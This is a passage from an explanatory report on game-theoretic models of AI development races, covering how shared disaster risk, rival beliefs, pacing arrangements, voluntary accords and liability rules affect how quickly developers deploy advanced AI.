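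Suppose that I is 1, S is 0, π is 0.5 and D is 10. If AGI is worth 8, the leader's expected payoff is 4 − 5 − 1 = −2, and the follower's is −5. Both players expect to lose, but leading is better by 3. If the disaster were ten times as bad, with D at 100, the leader would expect −47 and the follower −50, so the difference would still be 3.

This is the sceptic's argument about shared danger in its purest form.

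### The "suicide region"

Tan compares three values that AGI might have to reach before somebody deploys it.

The preemption threshold is the value at which leading becomes as good as following:

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

In the example, the race ends at 2, when the leader and the follower can each expect −5. Both players would like AGI to become more valuable before they deploy it, but if either waits, the other will deploy first as soon as leading is better than following.

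The survival threshold is the value at which the leader expects to break even, counting its own loss from a disaster:

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

In the example, it is 12. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region". Within it, players deploy although deployment makes even the leader worse off on average.

The social threshold is the value at which the two players together expect to break even:

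(I + 2(1 − π)D) / π

The 2 is there because each of them loses D in the disaster. In the example this threshold is 22. A leader that waited until 12 would still deploy too early for the players as a group, since it would break even while the follower's expected payoff would be −5.

The gap from 2 to 12 comes from the fear of being second, and the gap from 12 to 22 comes from ignoring the rival's losses. Gan similarly splits the incentive to race into a contest for the prize and the hazard externality.

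Keeping I, S and π as they are and varying D gives these thresholds:

| Cost of disaster to each player | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Social threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 22 |
| 100 | 2 | 102 | 202 |

Tan correctly emphasises that the suicide region grows as the disaster gets worse. It grows only because the value that would make deployment worthwhile goes up. Players do not become more reckless, since they deploy at a value of 2 in every row of the table.

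The result would be very different if the risk were private, meaning that a disaster hurt only the leader. In the example, the follower could then expect 0 instead of −5, and nobody would deploy until AGI was worth 12. A worse disaster would therefore delay deployment. Tan finds the same formula for a nuclear standoff in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to stay safe. There, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

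The social threshold is also too low if a disaster harms anyone besides the two players, because it counts only their losses. In a race between two companies, that leaves out almost everyone. In the opening example of this reference, the developer loses 10 in a disaster, its rival loses 10 and outsiders lose 80. Counting all 100 would raise the threshold from 22 to 102.

Tan supports the model by pointing out that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning about extinction. The model predicts this, but so would models in which developers think a disaster is unlikely or expect other people to bear most of the harm, so the observation does little to show which assumption is right.

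### Developers that think they are safer than their rivals

So far both players have had the same chance of deploying a safe system. Many developers don't believe that. If a player thinks that its own AGI would be safe with probability π_self and its rival's with a lower probability, π_rival, then leading has an additional benefit:

D(π_self − π_rival)

This is what Tan calls the "saviour premium", the expected ruin that the player thinks it would prevent by winning the race. The size of the disaster no longer cancels out, but a larger disaster now gives the player more reason to hurry.

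Suppose the player puts its own chance of safety at 50% and its rival's at 40%, with D still at 10. The premium is 1, which covers the cost of deploying, and the preemption threshold falls from 2 to 0. The player would rather deploy an AGI with no economic value than let its rival go first. If D were 100, a difference of one percentage point would have the same effect.

Tan sees this motive in the public positions of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, each of whom has presented his company as better to have at the frontier than some alternative. Even when sincere, such a belief can make the race more dangerous. If two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one must be wrong, and both will hurry more than if each trusted the other as much as itself.

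The same formula also covers a case Tan doesn't pursue, in which a player thinks its rival is safer. If the player puts its own chance of safety at 40% and its rival's at 50%, its premium is −1 and its threshold rises to 5, compared with 2.5 if it thought both had a 40% chance. A worse disaster is then a reason for the player to let its rival go first.

Tan uses the cancellation effect and the premium to argue that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, wouldn't slow the race. Players would expect a larger D, which cancels out if they consider themselves equally safe and speeds them up if each considers itself safer than the other. But if players learned from the accident that their systems are less reliable than they had thought, π would fall. Lowering π from 0.5 to 0.25 for both players raises the preemption threshold from 2 to 4, because the leader is less likely to collect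 the prize. A warning shot could therefore delay deployment in Tan's own game, but it would do so by making the prize look less certain, and the players would still give no weight to the harm.

### What the cancellation depends on

The expected cost of ruin cancels out only if it is exactly the same for the leader and the follower. That requires several assumptions, and the reliability of the result depends on them.

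In Tan's game, the size of the disaster doesn't affect a player's incentive to lead, but only because disaster is equally likely whoever leads. Safety improves with the time spent on research, and both players are always at the same level, so neither can get ahead by cutting corners. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a player can get ahead that way, so the size of the disaster matters. If a player in Tan's example could lead only by lowering its chance of safety from 50% to 40%, while its rival would deploy at 50%, leading would add 10 percentage points to the risk of disaster. The player's expected loss from disaster would rise by 1 if the damage (D) were 10, and by 10 if D were 100.

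For the expected ruin to drop out of the comparison between leading and waiting, the rival must also be certain to deploy if the player waits. Tan assumes this because the game describes the final stage of a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. If the rival might hold back, waiting would be less risky than leading, and part of the expected ruin would stay in the comparison.

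Finally, waiting together can't be an available outcome. Somebody deploys whether a player leads or follows. If neither player deployed when AGI was worth 2, neither would risk an immediate disaster and safety research would continue, which both would prefer to an expected loss of 5. Other models do allow both players to wait. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm facing a high enough risk wants to stop if its rival stops too.

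Tan adds a further condition, that both players lose the same amount in a disaster. In the two-player example, each player only needs to lose the same amount from its own disaster as from its rival's. A player compares its own payoff from leading with its own payoff from following, so a loss that is the same in both cases drops out of the comparison, even if its rival would lose more or less. A company that would face lawsuits only for its own disaster doesn't meet this requirement, and Tan's proposal to make the leader liable deliberately creates such a difference in losses.

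### Racing for something with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about companies, in a model where a safety failure leads to "doom". They explain in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that doom affects every firm, whether or not it caused the doom and even if it has left the market.

In the model, reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff for the firm that gets there if the market has fewer than a critical number of firms. In larger markets, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had stayed out of the race, so the firm has little to lose by joining and trying to come first.

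Armstrong and colleagues' formula can be used to show how such a cutoff arises. Suppose that winning safely is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 0 and a disaster costs every team 1. Enmity is then 0.5. With μ at 0.8, the teams can expect the following:

| Teams | Safety level | Winner's expected payoff | Each loser's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.47 |
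| 4 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| 5 | 0.32 | −0.36 | −0.68 |

The cutoff in this example lies between three and four teams. With four, even the winner would be better off if nobody built the AI, but losing is worse still. Before the race, each team has an expected payoff of −0.50. If one team quit and the others carried on as before, the quitter's expected payoff would be −0.60, so it stays in.

Quitting would look better if the rivals responded. If the three remaining teams saw that they had one fewer competitor and moved to a safety level of 0.53, the quitter would expect −0.47, slightly better than staying. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe a related effect, in which a firm that commits to slower and safer development leads its competitors to slow down too. This can leave all of them better off, but the commitment has to be believable, which is difficult to achieve.

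The researchers think their model also helps explain why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions of dollars in the race. A rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure on each firm to keep up, so a firm can want such a rule for selfish reasons. Until then, it would behave like a firm that wasn't worried.

### Whether more competitors make it worse

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same total resources among more firms makes doom more likely once somebody reaches AGI. Each firm tries to outpace the others by putting a larger share of its resources into speed, so the industry moves faster and spends less on safety. Their remedies include fewer firms and a cautious public project.

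Limiting the firms' resources, for example by restricting computing power, has a less predictable effect in their model. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. In a market with few firms, more resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety, so a limit on computing power could increase the risk.

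An earlier paper by one of the three researchers, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors, finding that the danger can be greatest with two. In the model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but loosening them past an unknown point causes a catastrophe that lowers every player's payoff by 1. The least restricted technology determines the risk for everyone.

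A player that is more careful than its rivals therefore reduces its chance of winning without making anybody safer. So in any equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same level of restriction, and the player that wants the prize most limits how strict that level can be. If only one player is unwilling to be careful, they all end up as lax as that player.

How reckless developers become depends mainly on how decisive a small advantage is. In an even race between two players, a 10% stronger technology might raise a player's chance of winning from 50% to 52%, or to 72% if the contest is much more decisive. Polborn shows that if the contest is decisive enough, every player abandons all restrictions, even if the prize is tiny compared with what that player would lose in a catastrophe.

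The two conclusions about the number of rivals differ because the models make different assumptions about when a developer's carelessness does harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's precautions matter only if it wins. With more rivals, it wins less often and so has less reason to take precautions. In Polborn's model, a careless player endangers itself whether it wins or loses. Additional rivals don't reduce that danger, but they make it less likely that a slightly stronger technology will change who wins. If the prize is small relative to the catastrophe, the temptation to be careless falls faster than the fear of catastrophe.

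Polborn's result may be too optimistic about crowded races, because additional players in the model bring no new dangers. All players face the same unknown limit, so if they all choose the same restrictions, ten players are no more likely to cross it than two. With real AI systems, each additional developer could make different mistakes.

Polborn opens with a historical case of a race for a decisive weapon that put everyone in danger. During the Second World War, some physicists in the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance were more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work went on. Polborn considers such precision a fantasy, since the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model,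 and suggests that 1% might have been a more realistic estimate. The episode shows that people in a race may limit the risk they will accept, but may also be the ones who judge whether they have reached that limit.

### When the developer behind gambles

Most of these models treat competitors as roughly equal, but a leader and a laggard can respond differently to the same danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study states that can deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. A failure would harm both sides.

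If the rival states are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners on safety to try to gain an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Helping the laggard could therefore make a race between bitter enemies safer, but it could make a race between milder rivals more dangerous by leading the laggard to use a technology it would otherwise have avoided.

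Technical safety work doesn't always solve the problem either. When states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer also makes them more tempting to deploy. The researchers find that the resulting deployment can cancel part of the safety improvement or even leave the states facing more risk than before.

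## Models where a shared loss leads developers to hold back

In Tan's game somebody always deploys, so no player can escape the disaster by waiting. If both players can wait, they can avoid a shared disaster together, and a larger disaster gives each of them more reason to try. In some models built on this idea, self-interested competitors can restrain themselves without a government forcing them to.

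### The informal argument

Askell and colleagues describe companies that either cooperate, by maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, or defect, by letting their investment fall below that level. Each company weighs four outcomes: both cooperate, it cooperates alone, it defects alone, or both defect. It cooperates if it expects cooperating to turn out better on average, given how likely it thinks the other company is to cooperate. A "shared downside" makes mutual defection less attractive.

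Making the outcome of shared haste worse doesn't always lead both developers to hold back. In this report's first example, two equally capable developers could each expect 50 if both were careful and 40 if both were hasty. If only one was hasty, it could expect 80 and its careful rival would get nothing. Suppose haste by both would now cause a much worse disaster, so that each could expect −20 instead of 40. A developer facing a hasty rival would rather be careful, but one facing a careful rival would still rush, so one would hold back and the other would race. Askell and colleagues exclude games of this kind when they list the factors that favour cooperation.

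In an AI race, one careless developer may be enough to cause the disaster. In that case, a shared loss also makes it less attractive to be the only one who rushes, which Askell and colleagues count as a separate factor called "low advantage". A developer's own haste creates the danger only if the rival holds back, because a rival that races creates it anyway. The loss therefore favours restraint in proportion to the chance that the rival will hold back. A loss of 100 counts as 90 if that chance is 90%, and as zero if the rival is certain to race.

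### From a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) turns this reasoning into a game between two countries. The report comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Each country chooses either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk, without knowing the other's choice. One country or the other is certain to build AGI first.

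The country that comes first gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below 50%. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents the risks of misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%. With a cost of 10, the expected payoffs are as follows, with Country 1's payoff first:

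| Cost of 10 | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Country 1 gets more by accelerating whatever Country 2 does (70 instead of 60, or 50 instead of 30), and so does Country 2. They end up with 50 each although they could have had 60. If the cost rises to 30, the payoffs become:

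| Cost of 30 | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

A country that expects the other to hold back now does better by holding back too, since it gets 60 instead of 50. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, and the game is a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what the other does.

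Abraham and colleagues summarize the result by saying that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs of AGI exceed the first-mover advantage. Their exact condition is easier to meet:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

In the example, coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, but accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first by only 25 percentage points. The temptation to accelerate is therefore 20, and mutual restraint is stable whenever the loss exceeds 20.

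Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large the loss is. In the right-hand column of either table, Country 2 accelerates and Country 1 bears the loss whatever it does, so Country 1 gains 20 by accelerating too. Tan's cancellation result applies to this case. Tan attributes the disagreement to timing, since Abraham and colleagues study countries still deciding whether to race, while Tan's players are already racing.

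A larger loss still helps, because it reduces how much the countries have to trust each other. In the example, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is greater than 20/c, where c is the loss. That chance must be more than two-thirds if the loss is 30, but only more than 20% if the loss is 100. A large shared loss can therefore make restraint worthwhile even for a fairly suspicious country, but not for one that is convinced its rival will race.

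The game assumes that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations. Suppose instead that the danger would impose a loss of 30 on each country if one accelerated and 55 if both did. A country facing an accelerating rival would then get 5 by accelerating and 10 by holding back. Each country would hold back whatever its rival did, so mutual restraint would be the only equilibrium.

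In a second version of the game, the countries choose a strategy and keep to it over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn something from ordinary AI progress. Suppose the cost is 10, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, and the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round is 90%. Restraint is stable if a country earns at least 1.1 more per round by holding back alongside the other than by accelerating alone. If the chance is only 50%, it has to earn at least 10 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when the countries expect AGI soon.

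It's far from clear that holding back would earn more in the meantime, since a country that accelerates may well have better products to sell. If accelerating alone earned 2 more per round than joint restraint, and AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the shared cost would have to exceed 38 instead of 20.

Both versions also assume that the countries are identical and agree about the risks and rewards. Abraham and colleagues conclude that even with well-aligned incentives, each side would need some way to verify what the other is doing. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a bleaker position, in which each country's dominant choice is to sabotage the other. Repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make matters worse, but accumulating existential risks could create conditions for cooperation in this model too.

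### Two firms that can change speed

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can respond to each other as the race goes on. Each chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, so two years of racing add 2 and two years at half speed add 1. The frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities.

The model's safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1, as safety research advances or institutions become better prepared. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard that may increase with the distance, and a disaster permanently ends their profits. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because systems already above the threshold stay dangerous until the threshold catches up.

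Each firm's profit grows at rate α for every unit of its own progress and shrinks at a smaller rate β for every unit of its rival's, so equal progress raises both firms' profits. Each firm maximizes the value of its future profits, discounted at rate r and weighted by the chance that no disaster has happened yet.

The firms can race forever, or they can pace, letting the frontier rise only as fast as safety does. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up while the leader decides whether to wait. Once both firms are at the safety threshold, they advance at g, the speed at which the threshold rises.

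In the simplest case, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Let r be 0.10 a year, α − β be 0.04 and g be 0.5. If both firms pace, their profits grow by 2% a year without any danger, and each firm is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02), or 12.5, times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow by 4% a year, but the hazard lowers the value of future profits as a higher discount rate would. With a hazard of λ a year, each firm is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.04 + λ) times its current annual profit, which is also 12.5 when λ is 0.02.

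### Three ranges of hazard

The point of equal value tells the firms which outcome they would prefer if they could choose together. It doesn't by itself determine what each will do alone. For a constant hazard, the exact cutoffs for the equilibria are:

Pacing is an equilibrium if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β).

Racing is an equilibrium if λ is at most (1 − g)α.

The lower cutoff here is 0.02, the same as the point of equal value. The upper cutoff depends on α. It is 0.04 when α is 0.08 and β is 0.04.

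| Hazard per year | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Chance of disaster in 20 years of racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.3 | 12.5 | 18% | Only racing |
| 0.02 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 33% | Both |
| 0.03 | 11.1 | 12.5 | 45% | Both |
| 0.04 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 55% | Both |
| 0.06 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 70% | Only pacing |

Below the lower cutoff, either firm would break a pacing arrangement. A firm that races from a level start sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same hazard as in a joint race. It also earns at least as much, whatever its rival does. If a joint race is worth more than pacing, the rival cannot deter the firm from racing.

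Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race forever. This corresponds to the coordination game with a cost of 30. In an example Fudenberg and Koh calculate, a slightly more capable firm slows down until its rival catches up, then finds that the rival keeps racing. It earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. This loss is small, but a firm that was sure its rival would keep racing still wouldn't slow down.

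Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Slowing to the pace of safety reduces the leader's profit growth by (1 − g)α, or 0.04 a year, but the leader escapes the hazard until its rival catches up. If both firms slow down, each loses only 0.02 a year, because it also gains from the other's slower progress. The range in which both equilibria exist is therefore wider when each firm's progress hurts the other more.

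A hazard just under 0.02 a year counts as "low" in this model, but it is not low by ordinary standards. Of the two outcomes, only racing is possible at that level, and it creates a one-in-three chance of disaster within 20 years. The firms accept this risk because they would lose only their own profits.

### Relying on a rival's wish to survive

A firm that pauses usually worries that its rival will continue, but the rival's wish to survive gives the paused firm some protection, even without an agreement between them. If the rival moves ahead, it takes control of the frontier, and a disaster would end its profits too.

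Fudenberg and Koh use this argument to calculate a minimum payoff that each firm can count on in every equilibrium, including those in which firms react to everything that has happened so far. They then calculate the highest probability of a disaster by any given date that still leaves both firms with that minimum. This upper limit holds if the discount rate exceeds α and safety advances at more than half of full speed. A rival that stands to lose little from a disaster has less reason to be cautious, so it provides little protection.

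Firms can also discourage each other from racing by threatening to race in return. Both pace until one races, and then both race forever. Between the two cutoffs the threat is believable, because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Above the upper cutoff the threat wouldn't always be believable, but the firms don't need it there.

Unlike in Tan's game, the shared loss doesn't cancel out here, because the firms can respond to each other over time and can avoid the danger by waiting together. Some of the cancellation would return if pacing weren't completely safe, because only the extra danger from racing affects the choice between them. If both firms faced a hazard of 0.01 a year even while pacing, racing would have to carry a hazard of 0.03 a year before racing and pacing were worth the same.

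### Where restraint breaks down

Firms that have already gone far beyond the safety threshold may not want to wait for safety to catch up. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.03, two equally capable firms would pause if catching up took no more than about 2.6 years. If it took longer, they would race, because a longer pause means more years without growth while the danger continues. With a hazard of 0.06, they would wait up to about 6.9 years. A call to slow down is therefore more likely to succeed early in a race.

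Hidden progress can also undermine pacing. Fudenberg and Koh study firms that see each other's systems only after a fixed lag, when those systems are deployed. A firm can then race in secret and build up a lead before its rival reacts. In the example, pacing survives a lag of up to about eight years if the hazard is 0.03, but only about eight months if it is 0.021. These lags are long because the example has slow growth. If every yearly rate were ten times as high, they would fall to about ten months and about three weeks, respectively.

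Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator of AI models, such as METR, could shorten the lag by working inside the companies and revealing their internal progress. Its findings would have to reach the rivals, who need to know whether to keep pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know the hazard. If one believes it is 0.03 and the other 0.01, the less worried firm will want to race, and the arrangement fails even if the more worried firm is right. Real developers disagree by much more. The model has only two firms, whereas a real pacing arrangement would have to cover several companies and probably more than one country.

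Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the lower cutoff falls from 0.02 to 0.01. This conclusion is more hopeful than that of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which making a technology safer can tempt states to deploy it. However, safety in Fudenberg and Koh's model advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. If safety researchers needed the newest models, a pause would slow their work too.

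The model could also be too pessimistic. Firms in it hold back because they would lose their own profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh say in their third footnote that pacing would be easier to support if firms also bore any of the losses to society. If a disaster cost each firm another 12.5 times its annual profit at the time, on top of its lost future profits, the hazard at which pacing is worth as much as racing would fall from 0.02 to 0.01 a year.

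### How groups behave when everyone can lose

The experiments with private risk did not test what people do when everyone can lose together. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested this in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If a group collected at least €120, its players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all of it, with ten groups at each level of risk.

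Reaching the target costs €20 a head if everyone pays an equal share, which leaves each player with €20. The table compares this with what players could expect to keep if nobody paid anything:

| Risk of losing everything | Kept if all pay an equal share | Expected if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

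With a 10% risk, the groups had no financial reason to reach the target. With a 90% risk, success was worth five times as much as doing nothing, but only half of the groups reached the target, and the other half fell just short. The players responded to the size of the danger, but a clear common interest didn't reliably lead them to hold back enough.

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) extended the experiment. They kept the risk at 50% and varied whether players had equal wealth and whether they could make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to pay. Without announcements, five of ten equal groups and two of ten unequal groups reached the target. With announcements, the figures rose to seven and six.

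Five equal groups succeeded, compared with one in ten in the original experiment at the same risk. One possible reason is that the researchers fixed the payments in the first three rounds, which put the equal groups on course for the target. With ten groups in each condition, small differences could also be due to chance. The improvement among unequal groups is more interesting because it suggests that statements nobody can enforce can still help people coordinate.

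These experiments made cooperation easier than it would be for AI developers. The players knew the exact target and saw the payments in every round. A player who paid less than the others gained only the money saved. In a race, a developer that holds back may also lose the market to its rival.

### Calls to pace the frontier

Developers have recently said publicly that they want to hold back together. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh, whose paper opens with his appeal, report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. In July 2026, a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had urged the US government to support an international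 effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the established companies and their profits.

Support for pacing is weak evidence that a company will slow down. In both tables above, a country that accelerates is better off if the other one doesn't. A developer that intends to race therefore has as much reason to ask its rivals to slow down as one that intends to hold back. A sincere call for everyone to pace, including the caller, is more informative because it implies that the developer prefers joint restraint to a joint race. But both sides in a prisoner's dilemma also have that preference, and they race anyway.

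Past commitments also give little reason to expect developers to hold back. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a 2023 statement, which Tan quotes, calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority, but the race continued. Askell and colleagues note that OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with another project, and to help it instead, if that project came close to building AGI first. The promise applies only if the project has suitable values and pays enough attention to safety, which is largely a matter of judgement.

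Public statements could still help if the companies are in a coordination game. Each might be willing to hold back if it were more confident that the others would, and hearing them say so could raise that confidence. In Tavoni and colleagues' experiment, groups succeeded more often when players could make non-binding announcements, which supports this possibility. However, those players could also see each other's payments round by round, while rival developers usually can't follow each other's progress.

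### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

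Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reports that the Accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules. It also doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan's model predicts that it won't slow the race. Signing it is therefore not evidence that a company is going more slowly than it could, which is the kind of restraint that matters for these models.

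The audits may matter more than the signatures. They could lead companies to take more care at a given speed of development. They could also help sustain a future pacing arrangement if they covered unreleased models' capabilities and the other companies saw the results. An audit of safety procedures that only the company and its board can read would do little to reassure a rival.

Two older schemes suggest that outside enforcement matters. Askell and colleagues compare the US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear companies inspect each other's plants and share good practice. People generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties. The Accord has no such penalties, although Open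 Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering turning it into binding regulation.

The companies' behaviour on the day they signed was mixed at best. Basu reports that OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. Altman said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which might relieve some of the pressure from investors. But OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. The evidence of restraint would be more convincing if a company visibly slowed its most advanced work to its own disadvantage and a rival then did the same.

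## Models where outsiders suffer most, and liability as the remedy

The models so far include only a disaster's harm to developers. Public economics, the branch of economics that studies taxes and regulation, focuses on people outside the race. On this view, developers take too much risk mainly because they keep the gains from speed while the public bears most of the losses, so they would take too much risk even without competitors.

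Suppose the developer in the opening example had no rival. It would gain 20 from a safe AI and lose 10 in a disaster, while outsiders would lose 80. The developer would profit on average from deploying as long as the chance of disaster was below 67%. If it also had to count the outsiders' losses, that threshold would fall to 18%.

According to Kolt (2024), AI developers underinvest in safety because they face competitive pressure and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. Fewer competitors or an agreement to slow down would relieve the pressure, but a monopolist would still ignore the harm to outsiders. To correct that, economists usually recommend a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they do to others. Legal liability has a similar effect when victims can sue for damages.

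### Firms that switch too early

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. Firms in each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses. Nobody knows at first, but each year without a disaster makes this less likely. If a disaster strikes, some sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage there continues.

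In the model, δ is the damage a sector does to society, and γ is the part of that damage that falls on the firm using the technology. The internalized share is γ/δ. A firm weighs the extra output from switching against its expected losses, using the same rule as a planner acting for society but with γ in place of δ.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that have switched would be stuck. The new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%. For a sector whose yearly damage would be four times its output, their rule gives these dates:

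| Share of the damage the firm bears | Year in which it switches | Chance at that point that a disaster is still coming |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 3% |
| 50% | 29 | 6% |
| 25% | 18 | 9% |

The date in the first row is also the best one for society. The exact years depend heavily on the assumed growth rates, but a firm that bears less of the damage always switches earlier.

If the potential damage is large, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, the best date for the last sector to switch moves from about year 40 to almost year 60. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and a short delay does little harm compared with being stuck with that damage.

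The sectors may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A uniform tax would delay every sector, but the platforms would still be among the first to switch. A tax tailored to each sector could correct the order by charging firms for the expected damage they don't take into account. For the firm in the second row, this tax would be about 20% of its output in year 29 and 12% by year 40. If the government can't tailor the tax, it could still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

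This model has no race, and its firms use AI rather than develop it. It also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans has argued that faster adoption may be better if people learn mainly through use and can reverse their decision.

### Firms that cannot pay

Liability works only if the developer can pay for the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed firms that are "judgment proof", meaning they own too little to pay what a court orders. If a firm worth 10 can cause harm of 1,000, the most it can lose is 10, so it acts as if the harm were 10.

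Suppose a precaution costs 1 and lowers the chance of that harm from 5% to 1%. It prevents an expected harm of 40, so it is worthwhile for society. But it reduces the firm's expected payment by only 0.4, so the firm doesn't take it. The firm still wouldn't take it if the harm were a million.

The legal rule makes some difference. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm however careful it was. This precaution lowers its chance of having to pay by four percentage points, so a firm would take it only if the firm was worth at least 25. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would count the precaution as reasonable care, taking it would remove the whole 5% chance of paying, so a firm worth at least 20 would take it. A firm worth 10 would not take the precaution under either rule.

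Shavell also points out that such firms engage in too much dangerous activity and have little reason to buy liability insurance, because their premiums would cover losses that would otherwise fall on their victims.

A race makes the problem worse. A start-up that expects to go bankrupt if a rival wins has nothing more to lose in court, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't make causing a disaster any worse for it than losing the race. A large company has more to lose, but a court still can't take more than the company owns.

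### Charging for harm before it happens

A government could charge an AI developer for the harm that actually occurs, or for the expected harm before anyone knows whether it will occur. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, compare the two in a model with a single developer. The developer can release its product to everyone at once or first test it on a limited number of users, and it can later release the product more widely or withdraw it. To represent limited liability, they assume the charge in any period can't exceed the developer's sales revenue.

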